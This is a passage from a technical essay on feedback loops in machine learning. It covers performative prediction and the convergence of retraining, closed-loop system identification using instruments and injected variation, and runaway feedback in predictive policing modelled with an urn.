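The term before the bracket is the loss on current data, and *learning* means reducing it. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, and *steering* means making that change as favourable as possible. If developers replace the stable coin model with the optimal one, the loss on current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, and the shift in the coin then lowers it by 0.0111 to 0.1833. Retraining would not lead to this replacement, because it reduces the loss only on current data.

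Steering matters more in the hypotension example when treatment rises steadily with the forecast. A forecast of 23% matches the resulting rate and has a squared error of 0.176. A forecast of 31% has the lowest error, 0.160, because it prompts doctors to treat more than three quarters of the patients, which lowers the rate to about 17%, and rarer events are easier to predict. A forecast of 40% prevents the most hypotension, since doctors treat everyone and the rate drops to 10%, but its error is 0.180. A hospital would therefore choose a different forecast depending on whether it wanted forecasts that matched outcomes, the smallest error or the least hypotension.

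*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them, and points out that the choice of loss function determines in advance which goal takes priority. Squared error rewards accurate forecasts, while a loss that counts only bad outcomes and ignores the forecast rewards whatever decision prevents those outcomes.

Kim and Perdomo study a narrower setting, *outcome performativity*, in which a forecast or decision can change a case's outcome but not the features behind it. In their example, a school warning system's risk score may bring a student extra help and so change whether the student graduates, but it cannot change past test scores. A function *p*\*(*x*, *ŷ*) gives the chance of the outcome for a student with features *x* who receives decision *ŷ*. Kim and Perdomo prove that developers can learn a simpler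 stand-in for this function that yields near-optimal decisions under many losses, so a school need not fix its objective before training. Their method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, which many hospitals could not ethically supply.

This setting suits a single hypotension forecast, which uses a reading that is already in the record. When the same patient gets a series of forecasts, treatment after one alarm changes the reading used for the next forecast, so the setting no longer fits.

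### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues concerns developers who repeatedly refit a model to the data from its latest deployment. The sequence of models converges to a single stable one if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. The *strong convexity* of the loss, γ, is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. When γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from the values that best fit the data. The *smoothness*, β, is the most that this slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. When β is large, a small change in the data can change the best-fitting parameters a lot.

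The proof follows two possible models through one round of retraining:

1. If the two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most ε*d* apart.
2. That difference in the data changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε*d*.
3. The best fit lies where the slope is zero. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of movement in the parameters, the two refitted models are at most βε*d*/γ apart.

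Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one model is unchanged by retraining, and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

For squared error in the coin and hypotension examples, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. In the coin example, ε is 0.2, and the model's distance from the stable model shrinks to a fifth of its previous size each round. In the hypotension example, ε is 0.75. A hospital that started from the old rate of 34% and kept refitting would publish forecasts of 34%, 14.5%, 29.1%, 18.2% and 26.4%, alternating above and below 23% and getting a little closer to it each time.

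Now suppose the doctors respond more abruptly, treating nobody at a forecast of 10% or less and everybody at 30% or more, with the share treated rising steadily in between. A forecast of 22% would come true, as the 1954 theorem requires, but ε is now 1.5. Starting from 34%, the forecast falls to 10% at the first refit, rises to 40% at the second, and alternates between the two forever. Each refitted forecast matches the latest records perfectly but is wrong by 30 points as soon as doctors act on it.

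Perdomo and colleagues show that every condition in the theorem is necessary, because without any one of them, retraining can fail to converge. In their example without strong convexity, the loss is linear in θ, which is confined between −1 and 1. The best fit is always at one end of this range, and retraining jumps from one end to the other however weak the feedback is (that is, however small ε is).

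"Performative Prediction" also shows that a stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of an optimal one, where *L* is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, developers therefore lose little by retraining until the model stops changing.

### Stable or calibrated, and still bad

That reassurance fails when feedback is stronger, even within the range where retraining converges. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. In a one-dimensional version with γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, θ can take any value from −1 to 1. Every data point equals *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2. The best fit to data at *z* is θ = *z*, so retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to 0.

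Substituting *z* = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ². The negative sign is harmless because only differences in loss matter here. The deployed loss therefore rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then to −0.08, and on towards 0, its highest possible value. Although each refit improves the match to the latest data, it makes the deployed model worse. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models still holds but is useless, since it allows a distance of 1.5 when no model is further than 1 from zero.

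In this example the problem arises when ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. Below that threshold, and under a further condition on how the data respond, Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill will find the optimum. They recommend estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model with the lowest predicted risk. This requires developers to deploy a variety of models and observe how people respond, which is reasonable for a music service but harder to justify in an intensive care unit.

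Good calibration does not rule out bad models either. In a single-author 2025 paper, Perdomo describes an event whose chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above 50%. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, so an audit would find almost no calibration error. But the event's chance stays at about 50%, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces. Always forecasting 0% would lower the chance to 1% and the error to 0.01.

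The same paper also shows that a forecaster can reach calibration by randomising even where the outcome jumps, a case the 1954 theorem did not allow. In the example of doctors who treat only patients with a forecast of 30% or more, the hospital could randomly give two thirds of patients a forecast of 29.9% and the rest 30%. The overall rate would be ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 10% = 30%, close to both forecasts. But the patients with a forecast of 29.9% go untreated and have a 40% risk, while those with 30% are treated and have a 10% risk. The arrangement still satisfies Perdomo's guarantee, which covers only checks that handle nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

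### Adding memory

The distribution map depends only on the model currently deployed. If a plant deploys the same model in January and again in June, the theory assigns the same distribution to both deployments, whatever happened in between. In a real plant, the two distributions may differ, because past repairs still affect the machines and staff keep the habits they have formed.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a function of both the deployed model and the current distribution. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) writes this function as a *transition map*, Tr(θ, Q), which gives the next distribution when model θ meets a population with distribution Q. Stability then requires a distribution that does not change while the model is in use, and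 a model that fits that distribution best. Brown and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to such a pair, with the model close to an optimal one. Their framework also covers groups that learn about a new model, or gain the means to respond to it, at different speeds.

A feedback loop can settle when the system has memory, meaning that its past behaviour affects how it responds now. The abrupt doctors' hospital alternated between 10% and 40%. If their habits instead change slowly, the share they treat might move each month only a quarter of the way towards the share that the current forecast would eventually prompt. With monthly retraining, the forecasts are then 34%, 28%, 24.3% and 22.8%, and they continue towards 22%. The doctors' eventual response is as strong as before, but retraining now corrects the model before they have fully reacted.

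Early results are misleading. After one month with the 34% forecast, the hospital would see a rate of 28% and might conclude that the forecast had a modest effect. If the hospital kept that forecast in place, it would bring the rate down to 10%. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic probably settles within hours of a change in navigation advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring model.

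Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop assumptions about the pattern of memory and let the data in each round depend in any way on all the models deployed so far, as a music listener's taste may depend on years of recommendations. They define stability for the whole sequence of models, which is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This is a more modest goal than convergence. The models in a stable sequence may never settle, and a different sequence might have produced better data.

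### Feedback mixed with outside change

Even a theory with memory attributes every change in the data to the models. Lee and Zrnic write their blend of endogenous and exogenous change as

D*ₜ*(θ) = (1 − α*ₜ*)D(θ) + α*ₜ*P*ₜ*.

In round *t*, a share α*ₜ* of the data comes from P*ₜ*, a distribution that the model cannot affect, and the rest responds to the model as before. Retraining now converges on the current stable model if ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest α*ₜ* in any round. This limit on ε is looser than before because the model affects only part of the data.

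In the example of the abrupt doctors, if 40% of the training records come from wards without the software, where the rate stays at 34%, the factor by which errors can grow each round falls from 1.5 to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Instead of alternating endlessly, the forecast slowly settles at 24.5%. This matches the average of the two groups but is wrong for every ward, because 18% of patients develop hypotension where doctors see the forecast and 34% do elsewhere.

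Outside data also make the target move. If an unrelated guideline cuts the rate on the other wards from 34% to 24%, the stable forecast drops from 24.5% to 22.4%. Lee and Zrnic bound such movements by

β/(γ − β(1 − α)ε) × α × W(P*ₜ*, P*ₜ*₊₁)

when the outside share stays constant. Here that allows a shift of 40 points, although the real one is about 2. The reason for the difference is that ε measures the strength of feedback but not its direction. In this hospital a higher forecast leads to a lower rate, which damps the disturbance. If feedback of the same strength pushed the other way, so that a higher forecast raised the rate, the full 40-point shift could occur. The theorem has to allow for both directions, and so it can be far too pessimistic about monitoring systems whose warnings prevent what they predict.

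Because the stable model keeps moving, Lee and Zrnic judge retraining by *regret*, the total extra loss compared with using each round's stable model. The regret from repeated retraining grows at most in proportion to the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. They checked this with credit data on 30,000 people and simulated applicants who adjust some of their features to improve their scores. When the outside component changed at random every round, retraining had less regret the faster that component's share faded. When the component stayed fixed, the order reversed, and a large outside share gave the least regret.

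### What survives strong feedback

All these convergence results require feedback to be below some limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what happens above it. Suppose the average outcome for a case is *s* + *bf*, where *f* is the model's forecast, *b* is the strength of the feedback and *s*, the *stable signal*, is a part of the outcome that the model cannot influence. Each plain refit with squared error replaces *f* with *s* + *bf*, so the forecast diverges if *b* exceeds 1. With *b* = 3, a case whose signal is 1 gets successive forecasts of 1, 4, 13 and 40.

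Developers often add a penalty for large forecasts, usually to keep a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of size δ, each refit gives (*s* + *bf*)/(1 + δ) instead. Repeated refitting converges to *s*/(1 + δ − *b*) whenever the absolute value of *b* is less than 1 + δ. With *b* = 3 and δ = 5, cases with signals of 1 and 2 settle at forecasts of 0.33 and 0.67. These forecasts are numerically wrong, but they keep the right order and proportion, even though the model influences the outcome more than the signal does. Where only the ranking matters, Hardt shows that rescaling the model after each round has a similar effect for positive feedback of any strength. If a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining with rescaling still leads to a ranking by quality, though slowly.

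A plant could accept this if it only needs to know which pump to inspect first, but a hospital that treats patients above a fixed risk could not, because it needs the actual risk value.

The ranking can also fail when feedback is stronger for some cases than for others, as Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback show. Suppose one group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and doctors respond to their forecasts as in the original hypotension example, so that *b* is −0.75. A second group has a 30% risk, and doctors never act on their forecasts. Retraining without a penalty settles at 40%/1.75, or about 23%, for the first group and 30% for the second. The model then ranks the first group as safer even though its untreated risk is higher, as the pneumonia model did with asthmatics.

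Hardt's equations also provide a way to measure the feedback from the ratio between successive changes in the model. The coin's parameter rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008, a ratio of 0.2, which is ε. The hypotension forecasts fell by 19.5 points and then rose by 14.6, a ratio of −0.75, which gives the feedback's direction as well as its strength. With a penalty, one multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ. Three successive models are enough, but an outside change between them, such as a new treatment guideline, invalidates the calculation.

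### Where a sensor system departs from the theory

The theorems describe the slow feedback loop of retraining. A faster loop runs within each deployment. On a ward, a model may issue thousands of scores, and each can change the patient reading used to compute the next. D(θ) includes the effects of this faster loop but does not model its individual steps, so a ward could satisfy the condition for convergence even while treatment there overshot from hour to hour.

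Nobody knows ε for a real ward or plant. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Collecting one would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models tried. Researchers instead invent a rule for how the population responds and apply it to real or artificial data, as Lee and Zrnic did with their credit records. These experiments can test the mathematics but can't show whether feedback in a hospital falls below the limit.

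The sensitivity condition also measures the distance between parameters, but staff see only scores and alarms. A tiny change in a parameter can move a patient across an alarm threshold, so a small difference between models can have a large effect on treatment. Perdomo notes that such thresholds violate the usual smoothness assumption. His calibration result does not need this assumption, but it holds only in the outcome-performative setting, where later readings do not respond to the forecast. The strong convexity assumption is also doubtful, since neural networks generally do not satisfy it.

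The basic theorem assumes that developers have unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues halve the permitted sensitivity for full retraining and require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of measured quantities. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, if three quantities require 1,000 cases, six require a million for the same precision. The mine pumps that Herzog and colleagues studied had only 11 failures. Each case must also include its true outcome, but a bearing that staff replaced before it failed has no failure date.

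The theory can help developers decide how often to release a new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that releasing every small update works well when feedback is weak, while gathering more data between releases converges faster when feedback is strong.

Outcome performativity assumes that a patient's outcome depends on that patient's forecast and not on anyone else's. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in a school with limited resources, because help for one student can mean less for another. It also fails on a ward with two nurses, where an alarm at one bed can delay treatment for another patient whose forecast has not changed.

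## Learning from sensor data while people are correcting the system

Control engineers replied that a model should learn how a system responds to action, because that relation stays the same when the policy changes. They usually have to estimate it from records made while people or automatic controllers were holding the system near its target, which is called *closed-loop identification*. Dahdah and Forbes (2024) note in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation* that running an experiment without the controller is often unsafe or impractical, especially when the system is unstable.

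### A heater that appears to cool the room

Take a room with a target temperature. Let *y* be the thermometer's deviation from the target in degrees, and *u* the heating power in kilowatts above or below its usual level. A disturbance *v*, such as cold weather or an open window, also moves the temperature:

*y* = *g·u* + *v*.

The analyst wants to know *g*, the effect of the heater. Meanwhile an operator watches the reading, or a recommendation computed from it, and corrects in proportion:

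*u* = −*k·y* + *r*.

Here *k* is the strength of the correction, and *r* is deliberate variation in the heating unrelated to *v*, such as a change decided by a coin toss.

An ordinary regression of *y* on *u* gives the right value of *g* only if *u* is unrelated to *v*. Solving the two equations together shows that it isn't:

*y* = (*g·r* + *v*)/(1 + *gk*) and *u* = (*r* − *k·v*)/(1 + *gk*).

The action contains the disturbance with its sign reversed, because cold weather makes the operator heat more. The regression slope is the covariance of *y* and *u* divided by the variance of *u*. Since *r* and *v* are independent, their products average to zero, and the factor (1 + *gk*)² cancels. With σr² and σv² for the variances of *r* and *v*, that leaves

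slope = (*g*·σr² − *k*·σv²) / (σr² + *k*²·σv²).

Suppose each extra kilowatt warms the room by 2 degrees (*g* = 2), the operator adds half a kilowatt for each degree the room is too cold (*k* = 0.5), and σv² = 1. If σr² = 1, the slope is 1.2, so the heater appears to have 60% of its true effect. If σr² = 0.1, the slope is −0.86, so the heater appears to cool the room.

With no deliberate variation, the slope is −1/*k*, or −2. Suppose that on a cold day the weather alone would leave the room 4 degrees below target. The operator adds 1 kilowatt, and the room ends up 2 degrees too cold. On a warm day the weather alone would leave it 4 degrees above target, so the operator removes 1 kilowatt, and the room ends up 2 degrees too warm. A line through those two points falls by 2 degrees per kilowatt. Every other day falls on the same line, because the line is just the operator's rule solved for temperature,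 which does not include *g*.

*On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) gives the same formula for precision machinery, with a separate value of *g* for each frequency of motion. In engineering, the *direct approach* is a regression that ignores the feedback loop. Here, the bias in its estimate of *g* is −*k*(1 + *gk*)σv² / (σr² + *k*²σv²). This bias is zero if nobody corrects the system or nothing disturbs it, and it shrinks as *r* grows. Dahdah and Forbes accept the direct approach where the bias is small.

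### Accurate forecasts from the wrong model

A real room also stores heat, so its next temperature depends on its present one. *Control-Channel Informativity for Koopman EDMDc under Behavior-Policy Data* (Wu, 2026) analyses the simplest such system, in which the next state is *a·x* + *b·u* plus noise, where *x* is the present state and *u* is the operator's control input. If the operator always follows *u* = −*k·x*, the next state is (*a* − *bk*)*x* plus noise, so the records can be used to estimate only *a* − *bk*, not *a* and *b* separately.

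In Wu's simulation, *a* is 0.85, *b* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.7, so the combination *a* − *bk* is 0.43. A room with *a* = 0.43 and a heater that has no effect (*b* = 0) would produce the same records, as would a room with *a* = 0.01 and a heater that cools (*b* = −0.6). With 800 readings and no deliberate variation, the fitted model's typical forecast error was 0.0199 under the usual rule, about the size of the noise, but its error in predicting the response to new actions was 1.08. Random variation with a standard deviation of just 0.03 cut the error for new actions to 0.029 and left the error under the usual rule at 0.0199.

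A test of forecasting accuracy would therefore have missed the fault. Wu proposes instead measuring how much of the variation in the action the state doesn't explain. If there is almost none, collecting more data under the same rule won't help.

General-purpose AI forecasters have the same weakness. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, Chronos-2, on a simulated house whose heat pump ran under an automatic controller. Given 21 days of records from the house, Chronos-2 forecast the room temperature closely as long as the controller kept to its usual plan. When the researchers shifted the planned temperature of the heating water by 6 degrees, the forecast did not change. The forecast did respond to the shift after they replaced those records with ones in which the heating had varied at random.

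Their measure, the *response gain*, is 1 when a model predicts a response of the right size and 0 when it predicts none. Longer records of ordinary operation lowered Chronos-2's forecast error without raising its gain. A much simpler linear model recovered a good part of the heating's effect from the ordinary records, probably because its form was close to the simulator's own dynamics. The right prior knowledge can therefore partly make up for a lack of variation in the data.

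### Adding variation and using it as an instrument

An *instrument* is a quantity that changes the action and is connected with the reading in no other way. The coin-toss variation *r* qualifies. In the heater equations, one unit of *r* changes the two measured quantities by

*g*/(1 + *gk*) for *y*, and 1/(1 + *gk*) for *u*.

Dividing the first by the second gives *g*. In the example, an operator who injects 1 extra kilowatt soon removes half of it, because the room warms and the operator heats less under the usual rule. Heating ends up 0.5 kilowatts higher and the room 1 degree warmer, so *g* = 1/0.5 = 2. The result does not depend on the size of *r* relative to *v*, and the analyst does not need to know *k*.

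Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, call this division of two measured responses the *joint input-output method*, though Evers and colleagues class it as indirect. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes an equivalent projection method. The analyst keeps only the part of the action that outside signals explain, here 0.5*r*, then regresses the reading on that part.

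This approach requires *r* to be unrelated to the disturbance. According to *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026), this holds when the signal comes from outside the loop and is independent of the noise. Turning up the heating because snow is forecast would violate this requirement.

Deliberate variation makes the room less comfortable, but with less variation it takes longer to get an answer. The table shows this trade-off for the heater, assuming the disturbance at each reading is independent of the earlier ones.

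| Variance of *r* | Regression slope (true value 2) | Typical deviation from target | Readings needed to estimate *g* to within about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.50 degrees | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | −0.86 | 0.59 degrees | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 degrees | 400 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.12 degrees | 100 |

The last column uses the instrument, whose standard error is (1 + *gk*)σv/(σr√*N*) for *N* readings. Wu proves the corresponding law for the system with memory. Information about the action's effect grows with the square of the injected variation, so a tenth of the variation requires a hundred times as much data.

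The formula also implies that good control makes learning harder. If the operator corrected three times as strongly, the analyst would need four times as many readings. Abdalmoaty and Smith find the same pattern at each frequency, with the poorest estimates where control works best. They also warn that the method divides by a measured quantity that noise can bring close to zero. Single estimates are therefore occasionally far off, and their theoretical variance can be infinite. Taking a geometric average over two or more experiments generally fixes this.

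Some industries routinely give up some performance so that their systems can keep learning. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) gives the example of mobile wireless systems, which put a sequence carrying no information into every data packet so that the receiver can keep adapting. The sequences use a good deal of capacity, but the system would stop working without them.

A hospital can't experiment freely with patients' blood pressure. It could keep correcting blood pressure and vary treatment only within the range that clinicians consider equally good, but getting an answer from so little variation may take years. Another option is to experiment where it is safe and apply the result where it isn't. Amria and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on deliberately varied records from other simulated buildings, which raised its response gain in houses outside its training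 data. The increase was largest when the model had only a short record of the new house. However, the gain stayed well below 1 without any variation in the new house.

### Relying on knowledge of the controller or the disturbance

The *indirect method* replaces the record of actions with knowledge of the rule. The analyst measures only how the reading responds to *r*, a response *T* = *g*/(1 + *gk*), and solves for

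*g* = *T*/(1 − *kT*).

For the heater, *T* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, so *g* is 2. This method suits an automatic controller whose program the engineers wrote themselves, but Evers and colleagues remark that exact knowledge of the controller is often unavailable. It is no safer than using the instrument, because both need the injected variation.

A correct *noise model*, a description of how the disturbance behaves over time, can sometimes make injected variation unnecessary. Suppose the heating acts on the next day's reading, *k* is 0.25, *r* is zero, and 80% of each day's disturbance carries over into the next. A regression of each reading on the previous day's heating gives −2, because that heating was a response to cold that has mostly persisted.

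The analyst can remove the persistent part of the disturbance by subtracting 80% of the previous day's value from each reading and each heating level. The remaining disturbance is new, so the earlier heating cannot have been a response to it, and the regression gives 2.

This method takes the least effort where variation is unsafe, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. An analyst who assumed that 50% carried over would get 0.8. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* that real disturbances are often too complex for such models. The calculation also assumed that the room stores no heat. In Wu's system, which does have memory, the heater's effect cannot be recovered without *r*, even though the noise is as simple as it can be.

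### Nonlinear and unstable systems

The heater equations are linear, so the effects of *r* and *v* add up, and the disturbance averages out. The disturbance may not average out in a nonlinear system. For example, if the reading depends on the square of the disturbance, disturbances of +1 and −1 shift the reading in the same direction instead of cancelling.

Meroi and colleagues use an indirect method for this case. They train a neural network on the response to injected variation, built so that the known controller is guaranteed to keep the learned system stable. For linear systems, the method finds the right answer with enough suitable data, even if the noise model is wrong. For nonlinear systems, a bias remains that is second order in the noise, so halving the noise cuts the bias to about a quarter. The bias comes from curvature in the system and the controller, and more data will not remove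 it.

One simulated system in their experiments roughly quadruples small deviations at every step unless the controller intervenes. In all 40 training runs, the direct methods wrongly learned a stable system, while the indirect method reproduced the instability. A generic network trained directly was also unsafe to rely on, because in 25% of runs the existing controller could not stabilise the system the network had learned.

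A second simulation used a robot with a hidden velocity. Meroi and colleagues scored predictions so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With little injected variation, the direct version of their method scored 95 while the controller was running and −28 without it, while the indirect version scored 97 and 64. With more variation but heavy, persistent measurement noise, the direct version scored −7 without the controller and the indirect version scored 61. The direct model had treated part of the noise as the robot's behavior.

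The indirect method requires a known controller. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) removes that requirement for linear systems, including unstable ones. Its method adds a known random signal to the feedback and uses that signal as the instrument. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so four times the data halves it.

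The controller still affects how many readings learning requires. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight controllers on one unstable system and found that one that barely stabilised it needed far more readings, because old injected signals kept circulating in the loop. Control can therefore be too weak for efficient learning as well as too tight. Their method allows a nonlinear controller, but the error bound then assumes that certain averages converge, which they can prove only for simpler cases.

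### When people do the correcting

The same arithmetic reverses the sign when people make the decisions. Anaesthetists give more of a drug to raise blood pressure when it is falling, so high doses accompany low pressure in the records, and a naive regression would suggest that the drug lowers it. A hospital can also supply the instrument *r* by randomly varying or withholding some recommendations, provided it can do so safely.

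Random changes in the recommended dose affect the patient only if staff act on them. If staff apply half of each change, the instrument still recovers *g*, but it needs four times as many readings.

People also change their rule for correcting the system. Suppose an analyst applies the indirect method to the heater using *k* = 0.5 from the written procedure, but the operators have grown tired of alarms and actually respond with 0.2. The measured response *T* is then 1.43, and the formula gives an effect of 5 when the true effect is 2. The instrumental-variable method avoids this error as long as the operators' habits are unrelated to *r*.

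A change of rule can even be useful. In Wu's system, if operators lower *k* from 0.7 to 0.3, *a* − *bk* rises from 0.43 to 0.67. Dividing that rise of 0.24 by the 0.4 change in *k* gives the true effect, 0.6, without an experiment. But if builders insulate the room in the same week, raising *a* from 0.85 to 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.85. The temperature records are then not enough to separate the endogenous change in *k* from the exogenous change in *a*.

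**Late action** is a milder problem if the delay is known, because the analyst can pair each change in *r* with the later heating and the later reading. Staff who respond after one hour on a quiet shift and four on a busy one spread the effect over many readings. An analyst who compares only simultaneous values may divide one near-zero number by another. People may also act early. An engineer's controller typically responds to past readings, but a nurse may notice that a patient looks pale before the pressure falls. Variation in treatment that looks spontaneous is then a response to the disturbance, so it can't serve as *r*.

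**Unrecorded actions** bias the instrument's estimate. If operators log a random half of their heating changes, the logged response to *r* is 0.25 kilowatts instead of the real 0.5, and the estimate doubles to 4. The estimate is also wrong when a recommendation prompts something besides the logged action. Suppose operators told to add a kilowatt also close a window, which warms the room by another 0.4 degrees. The instrument then gives about 3 for the heater because it includes the window's effect. Such side effects are rare with computerised controllers but nearly always occur when an alarm brings a nurse to the bedside.

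Several people may be correcting the same system. Evers and colleagues show that when two control loops interact, an experiment on one of them measures the machine together with the other loop's reactions. For example, if a heater warms a room by 2 degrees per kilowatt but a second person opens windows whenever the room gets warm, halving every deviation, the experiment will measure the heater's effect as 1 degree per kilowatt. That estimate will be too low by half once the second person leaves.

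## When the advice decides what gets measured

*Selective observation* means that records depend on where somebody chose to look. Doctors, for example, get blood results only for the patients they test. When a model's recommendation guides that choice, the resulting data can seem to confirm the recommendation. If police officers follow a model's recommendation to patrol an area, they can record more crime there even if the amount of crime stays the same.

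### An urn that learns from its own patrols

The best-studied case is PredPol, software that marks squares of 500 by 500 feet on a map for police to patrol during a given shift. Its algorithm comes from research on earthquake aftershocks. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, set it out, the expected crime rate in an area at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

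Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents, each recorded at a time *tᵢ*. Each incident immediately raises the expected rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. *Reported* incidents, which residents phone in, and *discovered* incidents, which patrolling officers come across, count the same, but only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the officer.

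To study the loop by itself, Ensign and colleagues replaced the algorithm with an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and all records come from what the officer discovers.

1. The urn starts with one ball for each past record, red for A and black for B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
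3. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the share of patrols A gets. This set-up favors the software, because an officer in a district always discovers crime at the true rate.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, so that each should get half the patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, which is determined by the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two most heavily recorded areas of Oakland, California, the final share would usually fall within three percentage points of 62%.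 The longer the history, the more closely the final share matches the imbalance already in the records. More patrols don't correct this, because an officer who spends 62% of days in A will make about 62% of discoveries there. If the officer chose the district by tossing a fair coin, the share of red balls would approach 50%.

Now let a patrol in A discover a crime 10% of the time and one in B 11% of the time. If *x* is the current share of red balls, the next new ball is red with probability

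10*x* / (10*x* + 11(1 − *x*)),

which is always slightly less than *x*. The share of red balls therefore drifts down to zero, and in the long run every patrol goes to B. A's fair share would have been 10/21, or 47.6%.

This result holds in the limit, which can be very far away. In the urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11. If both districts start with 100 records, B will have nine times as many as A only after about three trillion recorded crimes. The runaway is much faster when the gap in crime rates is larger or when old records expire, as in PredPol, which uses a limited window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues imitated that window by giving each ball a 1% chance of vanishing every day. With estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day in the two Oakland areas, the simulated urns moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area within 1,000 days,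 although its fair share was 56.7%.

### What residents' reports and filtering can do

Residents report crimes from both districts, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn with a weight between 0 and 1 and give discoveries the remaining weight. Their formula gives the following long-run shares of patrols for A.

| Weight of residents' reports | Crime rates 10% and 11% | Crime rates 10% and 20% |
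|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 1 (no feedback) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Any reports from residents prevent a complete runaway, but some error remains unless the forecast ignores discoveries entirely. The error is small if reports make up half the data and the districts are similar. It is large for offences that residents rarely report and for districts that differ, where a forecast would be most useful.

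The table also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of policing. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on predictive algorithms, collects evidence that contradicts this. One study of large American cities found that a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. Another estimated that Milwaukee's emergency line received 22,200 fewer calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Patrols can therefore also raise or lower the number of reported incidents.

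To correct for this feedback, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers discover, while keeping all those that residents report. Suppose an officer goes to district A on 90% of days and to district B on 10%, and the two have equal crime rates. Out of every 100 discovered incidents, about 90 come from A. The department keeps each one with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other district, which is 10% for incidents in A and 90% for those in B. That leaves about nine from each. In general, the number of discovered incidents kept from each district is then proportional to its true crime rate, however patrols are currently divided.

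The filter processes the data before they reach the software, so a police force can use it without access to the algorithm's internals. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's published algorithm in 300 simulations of one year each. Without the filter, the patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not converge to the right values. Adding the filter centred the shares on those values, though they remained noisy.

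In the 90-to-10 example, the method throws away 82 of every 100 discoveries. Survey statisticians avoid this by keeping every case and weighting it by the inverse of its chance of selection. Both methods require that chance to be known and above zero. If officers always go to the squares with the highest scores, the other squares produce no discoveries to weight. If officers choose when to visit a square, as PredPol's users did, the software's probabilities aren't the actual chances of a visit. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their solution may fail if discoveries do not track true crime rates. For example, if officers in A search people twice as thoroughly as officers in B, filtering would produce a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two.

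### Oakland's drug records

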